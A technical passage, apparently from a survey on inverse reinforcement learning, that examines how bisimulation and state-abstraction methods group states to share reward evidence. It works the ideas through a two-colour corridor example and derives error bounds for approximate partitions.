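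The policy-based metric was tested on tasks in which an agent must jump over an obstacle using only pixel input. Each of the 286 combinations of obstacle position and floor height was a separate task, and agents trained on 18 of them. In one of the three training layouts, with randomly altered images, agents using the policy-based metric solved 87% of the remaining tasks, compared with 41% for agents using the on-policy bisimulation metric. The experiment measured how well policies transfer and did not test reward inference.

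The metric has two drawbacks for reward inference. First, it requires the optimal policy in both states, but demonstrations show the expert's policy only in states the expert visited. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that copying actions in this way is impractical, because computing the distance requires the optimal policy of the new environment. They instead train a neural network on environments with known policies and rely on it to recognise similar situations elsewhere. Second, the metric merges too many states. Like the grouping by best action, it puts all six states of the corridor in one class, so the reward must be the same in every state and gives the agent no reason to move right.

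In *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics*, Melo and Lopes treat the choice of action as a classification problem and use a distance derived from the MDP to generalise from demonstrated states to others. They report generalisation similar to that of IRL-based methods with much less online computation. Their learner, too, produces a policy rather than a reward.

#### Compressing states by the expert's policy

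A softer version of this approach allows some loss of accuracy in return for fewer classes. In Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, the learner observes the policy of an expert who is pursuing an unknown reward. The ideal abstraction would minimise the number of classes plus a weight λ times the value lost by acting on classes instead of states. The authors know of no efficient way to solve that problem, so their algorithm, DIBS, minimises a related quantity:

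H(φ(s)) + λ E[D_KL(π_E(· | s) ‖ π_φ(· | φ(s)))]

H is the entropy of the classes, which is low when a few classes cover most of the expert's time. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a class's policy π_φ departs from the expert's policy π_E in one of the class's states. The average weights each state by how often the expert visits it. Abel and colleagues prove that a function of this quantity is an upper bound on the original objective.

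DIBS first assigns the states to classes at random. In each round, it moves every state to the class that best balances being widely used against having a policy close to the expert's in that state. It then recalculates how often the expert visits each class and sets each class's policy to the weighted average of its members' policies. It stops when the changes become negligible, which may happen at a local optimum.

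Abel and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler approach of creating one class of states for each best action. They argue that no such abstraction exists when the expert acts randomly, that very coarse classes can make later learning harder, and that the approach does not allow a gradual trade-off.

The test of DIBS used an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, with a reward for reaching the far corner and an expert who chose a random action 5% of the time. Using a single class lost about 0.45 in value relative to the expert, while using two came close to matching it. With λ at about 1 or more, the learned policies performed as well as the expert's. The four classes in one of the abstractions roughly corresponded to directions of movement.

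The two-colour corridor shows why classes that perform well by this standard can still be unsuitable for reward inference. Suppose a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 starts each episode at the red left end. For λ below about 50, the objective is lowest when all three red states form one class. For λ between about 50 and 3,500, it is lowest when the middle red state has its own class and the two red ends share another, because the expert behaves almost identically at both ends despite their different rewards. The expert never visits the blue states, so they have zero weight and could join any class without changing the objective.

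*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) makes the more general objection that abstractions of this kind are not usually bisimulations, so the smaller MDP can represent only the policies used to train it. One response is to use several tasks. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (Asadi, Abel and Littman, 2020) groups states that have similar optimal policies across a set of training tasks, then uses the classes to learn a new task. Extra tasks help only if they require different distinctions between states. An expert who wants to reach the left end of the corridor moves left everywhere, so adding this expert still leaves a single class. An expert who wants to reach the middle moves right from the left end and left from the right end, so adding this expert separates the two ends.

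Policy-based grouping has therefore been used to reproduce behaviour from demonstrations, but it remains only a candidate for choosing classes of equivalent states in IRL.

### What the agent can control

*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck et al., 2024) replaces reward with controllability. The method starts with inverse dynamics, which means predicting an agent's action from the states before and after it. An encoder ψ must keep enough information about each state to make this prediction as accurate as it would be with the full states. Two states s and t are then equivalent under action-bisimulation if ψ(s) = ψ(t) and each action has the same probability of leading from s as from t into any given equivalence class.

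The transition condition extends controllability beyond a single step. A wall affects an agent's next move only when the agent is beside it, but it also matters to an agent several steps away. The corresponding metric replaces the reward difference with the difference between ψ(s) and ψ(t), and the maximum with an average over random actions. The learner can therefore train on random movements without rewards or an expert.

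In the corridor, the smallest encoder that predicts actions perfectly keeps the position and drops the colour. An encoder that merged the left end with the middle could not distinguish a leftward push against the wall from a step to the right. Action-bisimulation therefore produces the three position classes from the transitions alone. An encoder that also keeps the colour predicts actions just as well, so the definition needs a preference for small encoders, which Rudolph and colleagues supply with a penalty during training.

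This approach assumes that the expert cares only about things the agent can affect. A driver stops at red lights but does not control them. If the lights change independently of the car, action-bisimulation merges the red-light and green-light states, and no reward on the resulting classes can penalise driving through a red light.

Action-bisimulation can also miss differences that the agent controls. Efroni and colleagues show that one-step inverse dynamics allows two states to be merged if no single state can lead directly to both. Consider two rooms that an agent cannot leave, one containing treasure and the other empty, with entrances in different parts of a maze. The state before entry is enough to identify the action that led into a room, so the encoder need not distinguish the rooms. The transition condition does not separate them either, because the agent stays put in both. The agent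 chooses which room to enter, but a reward function defined on the partition cannot assign the rooms different rewards. Rudolph and colleagues use action-bisimulation to prepare agents for ordinary reinforcement learning, so it is only a candidate for IRL.

### Goals

If the expert is trying to reach a particular state, the learner can consider possible goals instead of possible rewards. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang et al., 2022) defines an equivalence between pairs of a current state and a goal. An action earns a reward of 1 if it leads to the goal and 0 otherwise. Two pairs are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of equivalent pairs.

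The corridor example has 36 such pairs. Starting at the left end of the red corridor with the goal at its right end is equivalent to doing the same in the blue corridor. The 18 pairs with a reachable goal form nine classes, one for each combination of starting and goal positions within a corridor. The other 18 pairs have a goal in the other corridor, so they yield no reward and form a tenth class.

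Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also want to represent single states. They train one neural network to encode state-goal pairs and another to encode states, so that the goal's code minus the current state's code gives the pair's code. They prove that the state code is enough to learn the optimal Q-values for any reward that depends only on the state. The proof assumes that every state can be a goal and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof works because any such reward is a weighted sum of rewards for reaching individual states.

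This guarantee cannot carry over to a partition that merges states. A reward that depends only on the state can favour the red right end over the blue one, and a partition can express that reward only if it keeps the two ends separate. A partition that can express every such reward must therefore put each state in its own class, which provides no generalisation. To benefit from goals, a learner must use the matches between pairs. If it infers that an expert at the red left end wants to reach the red right end, the matching pair shows that the goal for an agent at the blue left end is the blue right end.

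Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested this kind of analogy with a simulated robot arm that operates drawers and buttons. They gave the robot an example of a similar task instead of an image of its own goal, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 28% for the best alternative method. The rewards in training came from known goals, so this is evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning.

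Goal-conditioned bisimulation is a candidate for IRL and could suit experts who pursue a single destination. There is no obvious state-goal pair for an expert who avoids certain places or balances several aims. The number of steps also affects whether two pairs match, as Hansen-Estruch and colleagues note, so crossing a corridor of three positions is not equivalent to crossing one of five. *ConTraIRL* (2026) infers rewards from learned abstractions of goals and dynamics, but uses contrastive training instead of bisimulation.

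### Alternating between reward and partition

A learner could also try to resolve this circular dependency by iteration. It guesses a reward, computes the coarsest bisimulation for that guess, uses the demonstrations to estimate one reward per class, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The scheme needs no features or goals. Many statistical methods similarly alternate between assigning items to groups and estimating each group's properties.

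Here, however, the process can merge classes but never split them. The learner estimated one reward for each old class, so the new reward is constant within each class. The old classes still meet the transition condition, which does not involve rewards. The old partition is therefore a bisimulation for the new reward, and the coarsest bisimulation is at least as coarse.

If the first guess of the reward is zero everywhere, all six states of the corridor fall into one class and stay there. A better first guess can still fail later. Suppose the learner starts with the three position classes and sees the expert walk from left to right in red and from right to left in blue, pushing against the wall at the end each time. At each position, the merged data contain one move in each direction, so the most likely single reward is constant, which makes both moves equally probable. The next partition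 therefore has one class instead of three, even though the data are evidence that red and blue differ.

Starting with six separate classes does not solve the problem. After red demonstrations alone, the estimated rewards differ among the red states but remain equal, at the prior mean, for the three blue states. No action leads out of the blue corridor, so the blue states merge into one class. Later blue demonstrations can then no longer show which blue position the expert prefers.

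Reinforcement learning agents face a milder form of this problem. Efroni and colleagues point out that an agent with sparse rewards may merge all states until it receives an informative reward, leaving it no guidance on where to explore. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that bisimulation methods may struggle when rewards are sparse or unavailable, and that the metric needs updating during learning. But such an agent can correct the partition once it reaches a reward, whereas the alternating IRL learner checks its partition only against estimates that the partition has already shaped.

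The alternating scheme could be repaired by estimating a separate reward for every original state and using the current classes only to encourage similar values, much as the Ising prior does for neighbouring states. Strong evidence could then give two states in the same class different rewards. Adding a tolerance to the reward condition instead would not be enough, because the estimates within a class would still be exactly equal. Even with the repair, the scheme remains a candidate, and it still depends on its first guess wherever demonstrations are scarce.

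### What the choice assumes about the expert

Three experts might all want to reach the right end of the red corridor. In the blue corridor, the first also wants the right end, the second is indifferent, and the third wants the left end. Their demonstrations in the red corridor have the same probabilities, but only the first expert's reward is constant within each position class. A learner that uses position as its only feature, or that relies on controllability, rules out the other two experts before seeing any data.

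Bayesian model comparison on red demonstrations cannot distinguish the position partition from the six-class partition either. Both allow any combination of rewards in the red corridor. If the class rewards have the same independent priors, every set of red demonstrations has the same total probability under both partitions, so the learner's initial preference between them does not change.

A few observations in the blue corridor would be much more informative. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 steps right from the blue middle with probability 0.85 if it wants the right end, 0.5 if it is indifferent and 0.15 if it wants the left end. Five steps to the right would favour an expert that wants the right end over an indifferent one by about 14 to 1, and over one that wants the left end by about 5,000 to 1.

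## Inferring one reward per class of states

Once a learner has a partition, inferring the reward becomes an ordinary IRL problem on a smaller MDP. The learner needs the transition probabilities, the demonstrations, and a partition φ that does not depend on the unknown reward, such as one refined from known features.

1. Build the quotient MDP. Its states are the classes, and P̄(y | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from class x into class y.
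2. Rewrite the demonstrations by replacing each state with its class and keeping the action. A walk through the red corridor becomes a walk through the position classes.
3. Infer a reward r(x) for each class x from the rewritten demonstrations.
4. Lift the result by giving each original state the reward of its class, R(s) = r(φ(s)).
5. Plan in the original MDP with the reward R.

Arora and Doshi describe a template that many IRL methods fit. The learner guesses a reward, solves the MDP for it, compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. Here the whole loop takes place in step 3, so the learner solves the small MDP many times and the original one only once.

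The first two steps require all states in a class to have the same available actions. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) meet this requirement in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* by splitting any class whose states differ in their available actions. If the partition comes from an MDP homomorphism, step 2 must also translate the actions.

As an alternative to step 5, Abel and colleagues lift the quotient's optimal policy instead of the reward, which needs no further planning. Both methods give optimal behaviour for the lifted reward when the partition is exact. When it is approximate, planning in the original MDP lets the agent act differently in two states of the same class if their transition probabilities make different actions optimal.

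Step 3 relies on the transition probabilities for evidence about places the expert avoids. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) compared several Bayesian methods on a 3-by-3 grid with 50 demonstrated steps and one unsafe tile with a reward of −30. A method that ignored the transition probabilities rated this tile no lower than most others, because the expert never visited it. Adding a transition model to that method corrected the mistake.

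### Transitions in an approximate quotient

If the partition meets the transition condition exactly, the learner can copy a class's transition probabilities from any of its states. Otherwise it has to combine different values. Abel and colleagues use a weighted average:

P̄(y | x, a) = Σ_(s in x) w(s) P(y | s, a)

The weights w(s) must sum to 1 within each class but are otherwise free. Equal weights are the simplest choice. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) weights each state by its share of a policy's visits to the class. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) lets the weights differ between actions. This suits probabilities estimated from experience, because an agent may have tried moving left mostly in red and moving right mostly in blue.

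Suppose moves in the blue corridor fail with probability 0.05 and moves in the red one never fail. With equal weights, moving right from the middle class succeeds with probability 0.975. If the weights are instead based on the visits of an expert who never enters the blue corridor, the probability is 1.

Averaging also discards information. Rosas traces bisimulation back to lumpability, a condition under which a Markov chain remains one after its states are merged. An approximate quotient can violate this condition. In the example, a failed move shows that the corridor is blue, so the next move will fail with probability 0.05, but the averaged quotient still gives 0.025.

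Schmidt and colleagues compare averaging with two more cautious constructions. One keeps an interval for each probability, here 0.95 to 1. The other turns the quotient into a game in which an opponent first picks a state from the class and the agent then chooses an action, knowing that state's transition probabilities. They prove that both constructions give worst-case and best-case values that bound the true value for an agent that tries to reach or avoid certain states. Averaging can give a value that is too high or too low, with no indication of the error.

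These constructions give a range of values, but the Boltzmann likelihood requires a single Q-value for each action. A learner could run the inference at both ends of the range. In the corridor inference below, the posterior is 0.930 if no move fails and 0.929 if every move fails with probability 0.05, so the choice hardly matters there.

A learner can also avoid averaging by sharing only the rewards and keeping the original transition probabilities. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this to combine demonstrations from several environments that have the same reward. It computes each demonstration's likelihood using the transition probabilities of the environment it came from, then multiplies the likelihoods. Red and blue could be treated as two such environments, but the learner would then have to solve the original MDP for every candidate reward.

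### The posterior over class rewards

In the Bayesian version of step 3, the posterior over class rewards is

Pr(r | D) ∝ Pr(r) × Π_(s,a)∈D exp(βQ̄*(φ(s), a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ̄*(φ(s), a′))

Q̄* is the optimal Q-function of the quotient MDP with reward r. The formula depends on a demonstrated state only through its class, so the same action in two states of one class contributes the same factor. Let π_r(a | x) be the Boltzmann probability of action a in class x, and let n(x, a) be the number of times the expert takes action a in any state of that class. The posterior is then

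Pr(r | D) ∝ Pr(r) × Π_x Π_a π_r(a | x)^n(x, a)

For example, if the expert moves right three times from the red middle and twice from the blue middle, the five moves together contribute the factor π_r(right | middle)⁵ to the likelihood.

This pooling breaks trajectories into separate steps, which Bayesian IRL permits. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the ability to use partial demonstrations or non-consecutive state–action pairs among the method's advantages. Leaving out the colour of the next state also loses no information about the reward because, as Bajgar and colleagues note, the probabilities of the observed transitions do not depend on the reward and so cancel out of the posterior.

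For an exact partition, the learner gets the same result as it would in the original MDP with rewards required to be equal within each class. This is because value iteration starts with all Q-values at zero and applies the Bellman update repeatedly. Under the two bisimulation conditions, each update keeps Q-values equal within classes, so the final Q-values are equal within classes too. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that a partition is a bisimulation exactly when the Bellman update turns every function that is constant on its classes into another such function.

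Putting the prior directly on the class rewards r keeps its variance from depending on class size. Suppose the learner instead starts with an independent normal prior for each state's reward, with mean 0 and variance σ², and then requires the m states of a class to have equal rewards. The class reward then has variance σ²/m. In a corridor with 100 colours, every class reward would start with variance σ²/100, merely because the corridor has many copies.

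### The inference in the two-colour corridor

Suppose the learner groups the corridor's states by position and assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that the reward of 1 is at the right end and that it is at the left end. Let β = 1. The expert starts at the red left end and moves right twice.

If the reward is at the right end, the Q-values are the same as in the earlier example of the Boltzmann expert. If the reward is at the left end, the optimal values of the left end, middle and right end are 10, 9 and 8.1, so moving right from the left end has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. All the Q-values and choice probabilities are as follows.

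| Class | Action | Q̄* if right end pays | Probability | Q̄* if left end pays | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | Left | 7.29 | 0.308 | 10.00 | 0.711 |
| Left end | Right | 8.10 | 0.692 | 9.10 | 0.289 |
| Middle | Left | 7.29 | 0.153 | 9.00 | 0.847 |
| Middle | Right | 9.00 | 0.847 | 7.29 | 0.153 |
| Right end | Left | 9.10 | 0.289 | 8.10 | 0.692 |
| Right end | Right | 10.00 | 0.711 | 7.29 | 0.308 |

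The expert moved right from both the left end and the middle. These moves have probability 0.692 × 0.847 = 0.586 if the reward is at the right end, and 0.289 × 0.153 = 0.044 if it is at the left end. The posterior probability that the reward is at the right end is therefore 0.586 / (0.586 + 0.044) = 0.93. Because the classes contain states of both colours, this posterior applies to the blue corridor as well as the red one.

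A learner with independent rewards for the two colours has four hypotheses to consider, each with a prior probability of ¼.

| Red corridor pays at | Blue corridor pays at | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | Right end | 0.586 | 0.465 |
| Right end | Left end | 0.586 | 0.465 |
| Left end | Right end | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Left end | Left end | 0.044 | 0.035 |

The first two rows add up to the same 0.93 for the red right end. For the blue right end, the first and third rows add up to 0.5, which is exactly the prior.

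With shared classes, the posterior mean reward in the blue corridor is 0.93 at the right end and 0.07 at the left end, so the agent always moves right. With independent rewards, the mean is 0.5 at both ends, so an agent that starts at either end stays there, and one that starts in the middle has no reason to prefer a direction.

Suppose the learner also sees the expert move right once from the blue middle. With shared classes, this multiplies the odds by 0.847 / 0.153 ≈ 5.5 and raises the posterior for both colours to 0.987. With independent rewards, the blue posterior rises to 0.85 and the red one stays at 0.93. This assumes that colour does not matter to the expert; if it does, the shared posterior is overconfident.

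### Other priors that connect the colours

The improvement from 0.5 to 0.93 is relative to an independent prior. Bisimulation is only one reason to connect the two colours, and a prior can also connect them partially. Let q be the prior probability that both corridors pay at the same end. After the red demonstration, the probability that the blue right end pays is

0.93q + 0.07(1 − q)

This is 0.5 for q = 0.5, about 0.76 for q = 0.8 and 0.93 for q = 1. The Ising prior of Ramachandran and Amir can have this effect. The red and blue right ends differ in only one feature, so they count as neighbours, and the prior can favour equal rewards for them. In tests on adventure games, which did not use bisimulation, this prior gave substantially smaller reward errors than uniform and Gaussian priors.

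A reward that is a weighted sum of features can connect the colours just as strongly as shared classes do. Suppose the reward has one weight for each position and one for each colour. A colour's weight adds the same amount to every state in its corridor, and the agent cannot change colour, so the colour weights do not affect its choices. The position weights learned from red demonstrations determine the behaviour in blue, and the blue posterior is again 0.93. The best behaviour can differ between the corridors only if the features include combinations such as "blue and at the right end".

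An experiment that compares bisimulation classes only with a prior that treats each state's reward as independent therefore cannot show that bisimulation caused an improvement. It also needs a baseline that connects the rewards of different states through their features. Compared with such a baseline, bisimulation adds a check that grouped states have matching transitions, and it produces a smaller MDP for planning.

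### The maximum-entropy version

Step 3 can also use a non-Bayesian method, such as maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and co-workers introduced. As Arora and Doshi describe it, this method finds the probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the average feature counts of the demonstrations and has the greatest entropy, so that it adds as few other assumptions as possible.

On a quotient MDP, each class can have its own feature, which is 1 in that class and 0 elsewhere. Each feature count is then the discounted number of visits to that class. The learner raises the reward of any class the demonstrations visit more often than its current model predicts, and lowers the reward of any class they visit less often.

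In the corridor, a learner that starts with zero rewards considers all four sequences of two moves equally likely. The first comparison with the expert's two moves right gives these numbers:

| Class | Visits in the demonstration | Predicted visits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1.00 | 1.86 | −0.86 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| Right end | 0.81 | 0.20 | +0.61 |

The first update therefore raises the reward of the right end most, in both red and blue. With a single demonstration, the updates never converge. Only one of the four sequences reaches the right end, so matching the demonstration exactly would require that sequence to have probability 1, which no finite rewards can achieve.

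A prior that makes large rewards improbable solves the problem. Choi and Kim (2011) showed that most earlier IRL algorithms can be written as a search for the most probable reward in a Bayesian framework. Many of them can therefore be changed in the same way, to infer one reward per class instead of one per state.

### Sharing evidence without hard classes

Hard classes share evidence completely or not at all. A softer version gives similar states correlated rewards and lets the correlation fade with distance. Its prior is a Gaussian process, under which the rewards of any set of states have a joint normal distribution:

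Pr(R | D) ∝ exp(−½ RᵀK⁻¹R) × Π_(s,a)∈D π_R(a | s)

K(s, t) = σ² exp(−d(s, t)/ℓ)

R is the list of rewards for all the original states, and π_R is the Boltzmann policy for R in the original MDP. The kernel K(s, t) is the prior covariance between the rewards of s and t, and ℓ sets how quickly this covariance falls as the distance d between the states grows. The distance d must be a version of the bisimulation metric that does not require the unknown reward. If all the off-diagonal entries of K are zero, the rewards are independent under the prior. If the correlation is 1 within classes and 0 between them, the result is the hard-class version.

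*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* provides a way to compute this, although its kernel compares features instead of using a bisimulation metric. It estimates the rewards u at a limited number of points, often the states that the demonstrations visit. The rewards of all the states then follow from

R = K_(all, u) K_(u, u)⁻¹ u

Here K_(u, u) contains the covariances among the chosen points, and K_(all, u) contains those between all the states and the chosen points. The method looks for the u that maximises the log probability of the demonstrations plus the log probability of u under the prior. It also learns the kernel parameters.

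Suppose each state in the corridor has a known brightness, which is 1 at the red right end, 0.9 at the blue right end and 0 elsewhere. The learner replaces the reward difference in the bisimulation metric with the difference in brightness. The distances are then the same as in the earlier example where the blue right end had a reward of 0.9. The two right ends are 1.0 apart, while the red middle and red right end are 5.26 apart. With ℓ = 2, the correlation is 0.61 between the right ends and 0.07 between the red middle and red right end.

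If the learner infers rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the three red positions, the formula gives about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.60 for the blue ones. The agent would therefore move right in the blue corridor too. With this prior, unlike with a hard class, demonstrations in the blue corridor can change the blue estimates without forcing the red ones to match.

The soft version also avoids the arbitrary choices of clustering. Clustering with a tolerance of 0.5 had to group the violet corridor, which is halfway between the red and blue corridors, with one or both of them. Under the kernel, the right end of the violet corridor has a correlation of 0.78 with the right end of each of the other two.

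The function exp(−d/ℓ) is not a valid covariance for every metric d, because it can imply a negative variance for some weighted sum of rewards. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead starts with positive definite kernels, which always give valid covariances, and derives a distance between states from them. It also proves that this distance bounds differences in value. The work concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, so an IRL learner would have to replace the reward in this distance as well.

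Soft sharing has precedents. Ferns and colleagues suggested using their metrics to improve nearest-neighbour estimates of value, and Melo and Lopes used a metric-based kernel to predict actions. *Apprenticeship learning via soft local homomorphisms* (2010) extends the expert's policy to unvisited states when demonstrations cover a small part of a large state space. The extended policy can also supply the feature counts that an IRL method needs. In all three, similar states share values or actions instead of rewards.

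### What the classes save

For the two-colour corridor, the savings from hard classes are as follows.

| | Independent states | Position classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown rewards | 6 | 3 |
| Two-move demonstrations needed for a posterior of 0.93 in both colours | 2 | 1 |
| Transition probabilities in the MDP's table | 72 | 18 |

The first two reductions grow with the number of colours. With 100 colours, the learner would still have three unknown rewards instead of 300, and would need one demonstration instead of 100.

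Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that the number of expert samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the learner can ask for the expert's action in any state and the expert always gives the same answer in a given state. After states are merged, this minimum grows with the number of classes instead. If the expert also acts the same way throughout each class, one answer per class is enough to learn the whole policy.

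Having fewer classes helps some methods more than others. Arora and Doshi report that a bound on the error in learned feature counts grows linearly with the number of features for some methods, but only logarithmically for maximum-entropy methods. With one feature per class, going from 2,000 classes to 1,000 halves the linear bound but lowers the logarithmic one by only about 9%.

The same is true of the computation needed for planning. On grids of three sizes, Bajgar and colleagues measured how long different samplers took to produce one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw from the posterior.

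| States | PolicyWalk (Ramachandran and Amir) | ValueWalk (Bajgar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 0.77 s |

PolicyWalk was about 27 times as fast with 36 states as with 144. ValueWalk was only 8% faster with the smaller number, because it avoids most of the planning by proposing Q-values and computing the reward from them with the Bellman equation. For example, if moving right from the middle is worth 9, the right end is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward in the middle must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The grids were separate problems and not quotients of one another, so these times only suggest that merging states could save a lot of computation with PolicyWalk, the older sampler, and little with ValueWalk.

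Finding the partition requires extra computation, which reduces these savings. Partition refinement takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations, while one round of value iteration takes on the order of |A||S|², so refinement takes about as long as |S| rounds. For γ = 0.9, value iteration needs 66 rounds to reduce an initial error of 10 to below 0.01. With 1,000 states and ignoring constant factors, finding the partition therefore takes about as long as solving the original MDP 15 times. This is small compared with the savings for a sampler that plans thousands of times, provided that many states merge.

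The kernel version saves no planning, because every original state remains in the MDP, and it also needs the metric, which takes more computation. Arora and Doshi describe a different way to save planning, using bisimulation to measure how close two MDPs are. If a candidate reward produces an MDP that closely matches one the learner has already solved, the learner can reuse the earlier solution.

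## When the abstraction is sound

In the corridor, sharing evidence between colours gave the right answer because the expert valued both colours alike. More generally, grouping states adds no error if the partition is a bisimulation for the expert's true reward. If the partition is only approximately a bisimulation, the error is bounded, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. If the expert values states in the same class differently, the inference can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

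### The exact case

Suppose the partition φ is a bisimulation for the expert's true reward. Then:

1. Q*(s, a) = Q*(t, a) for every action a whenever s and t are in the same class.
2. A Boltzmann expert chooses each action with the same probability in s as in t.
3. If a class reward r explains the abstracted behaviour in the quotient MDP, then the lifted reward R(s) = r(φ(s)) explains the original behaviour equally well.

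The first statement follows from the value-iteration argument in the previous section. At every update, s and t have the same immediate reward by the reward condition and the same expected future value by the transition condition, so their Q-values stay equal.

The second statement follows because a Boltzmann expert's choice in a state depends only on the Q-values there. For the third, the lifted reward is constant on each class by construction and the transition condition does not involve rewards, so the partition is also a bisimulation for the lifted reward. Each update in the original MDP then matches the corresponding update in the quotient, so each state has the same Q-values as its class. An action that is optimal for a class is therefore optimal in all its states, and the Boltzmann probabilities are also the same.

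The third statement holds under the transition condition alone. A learner whose partition does not fit the true reward may therefore still find a reward that explains the demonstrations, but that reward will not be the true one.

*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that most methods of aggregating states lack the theoretical tools to show that they preserve optimal policies. It names bisimulation and MDP homomorphisms as the exceptions.

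#### Ties

An optimal expert can act differently in two states of the same class if several actions are equally good. Suppose that, in both colours, the reward is 1 in the middle and at the right end, and 0 at the left end. At the right end, pushing against the wall and stepping back to the middle both have value 10. The expert might always push in red and always step back in blue.

In the pooled demonstrations, the expert then takes both actions at the right end, so the learner needs a class reward that makes both optimal. The red demonstrations alone imply that the reward in the middle is no higher than the reward at the right end. Adding the blue ones implies that the two rewards are equal, which is true here. Different tie-breaking is therefore harmless in the exact case and can even narrow down the possible rewards.

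#### Explaining the behaviour is not finding the reward

The third statement guarantees that the lifted reward is in the feasible set, but not that it is the true reward. If only the right ends actually give reward, the feasible set still contains the reward from the earlier example, which is 100 in the middle and at the right end. Under that reward, an agent at the right end can alternate between the two positions and still be optimal. Its return under the true reward is about 5.26, while the expert's is 10. If the learner lifts this reward to both colours, the agent may do the same in the blue corridor. An exact partition adds no errors, but lifting copies any error in the class reward to every state in the class. A Boltzmann expert's choices rule out many of these alternative rewards, but not those that differ from the true reward by potential shaping.

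### How errors grow in an approximate partition

Now suppose that φ is an (ε_R, ε_T)-approximate bisimulation for the true reward. Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so that no value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ). For each class, the quotient MDP either averages the rewards and transition probabilities of the states or copies those of one state. Let q(s, a) be the quotient's optimal Q-value for action a in the class of s. The aim is to bound the difference between q and the true Q*.

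The first step is to apply one Bellman update to q, using the rewards and transition probabilities of the original MDP. If q were exact, nothing would change. Otherwise, the change is at most

ε_R + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ))

The first term is the reward error. The second comes from differences in the probabilities of moving into each class, which total at most ε_T. Because the probabilities sum to 1 in both cases, any excess in some classes is matched by a shortfall in others, so at most ε_T/2 of the probability is assigned to the wrong class. Moving it changes the expected next value by at most R_max/(1 − γ) per unit of probability.

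This is the error from a single step. Let δ be that error and e the largest gap between q and Q*. An update leaves Q* unchanged and reduces its distance from any other Q-function to at most γ times what it was. The gap therefore satisfies e ≤ γe + δ, which gives e ≤ δ/(1 − γ). Written out, the bound is

|Q*(s, a) − q(s, a)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) prove both steps as separate lemmas in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They measure errors from the class average instead of between pairs of states. The same bound holds because the average can't be further from a state than the most distant member of its class is.

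The bound on the Q error in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) omits the final division by 1 − γ. It equals the single-step error plus a term for misjudging which environment the agent is in. The corridor shows that this bound is too small. If the reward at the blue right end is 0.9 but the quotient uses the red reward of 1, the quotient gives a value of 10 where the true value is 9. This error of 1.0 equals the full bound, whereas the single-step formula allows only 0.1.

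#### From wrong values to lost reward

An agent that plans with q may choose the wrong action. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of Singh and Yee that bounds the resulting loss. If q is wrong by at most e, it can be e too high for the chosen action and e too low for the best one, so each decision loses at most 2e. Over all future steps, the loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). Combining this with the bound on the Q error gives the approximation part of the loss bound in Jiang and colleagues' paper.

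A different argument gives a smaller number. Compare the best value in the original MDP with the best value in the quotient, and then compare the quotient's best policy in the quotient with the same policy in the original. The Q-error bound limits each difference, and the triangle inequality adds them up. *Model approximation* takes this route for approximate models in general. The result for an abstraction is

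loss ≤ 2ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T R_max/(1 − γ)²

*Deep Model-based RL* (Cevher, 2020) states this bound without proof, alongside the looser one. With γ = 0.9, this bound is ten times as tight. The following table uses R_max = 1, so no policy's discounted return can exceed 10.

| Bound on | ε_R = 0.1, ε_T = 0 | ε_R = 0, ε_T = 0.1 | Both 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q error | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Policy loss, by the triangle inequality | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
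| Policy loss, by the Q error | 20 | 90 | 110 |

A loss bound above 10 is useless because no agent can lose more than 10. The actual losses in the corridor are far smaller. When the blue right end gives a reward of 0.9, moving right is still optimal everywhere, so the agent loses nothing.

The transition term is especially loose. Suppose that both right ends give a reward of 1 and that moves in the blue corridor fail with probability 0.05, so ε_T = 0.1. The largest Q error of a quotient that copies the red probabilities is then about 0.085, but the bound is 4.5. The bound allows for errors that replace the best possible future with the worst at every step, whereas a failed move only delays the agent slightly. The bound gets looser as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the same ε_T gives a bound of 495 on the Q error, although the highest possible value is 100.

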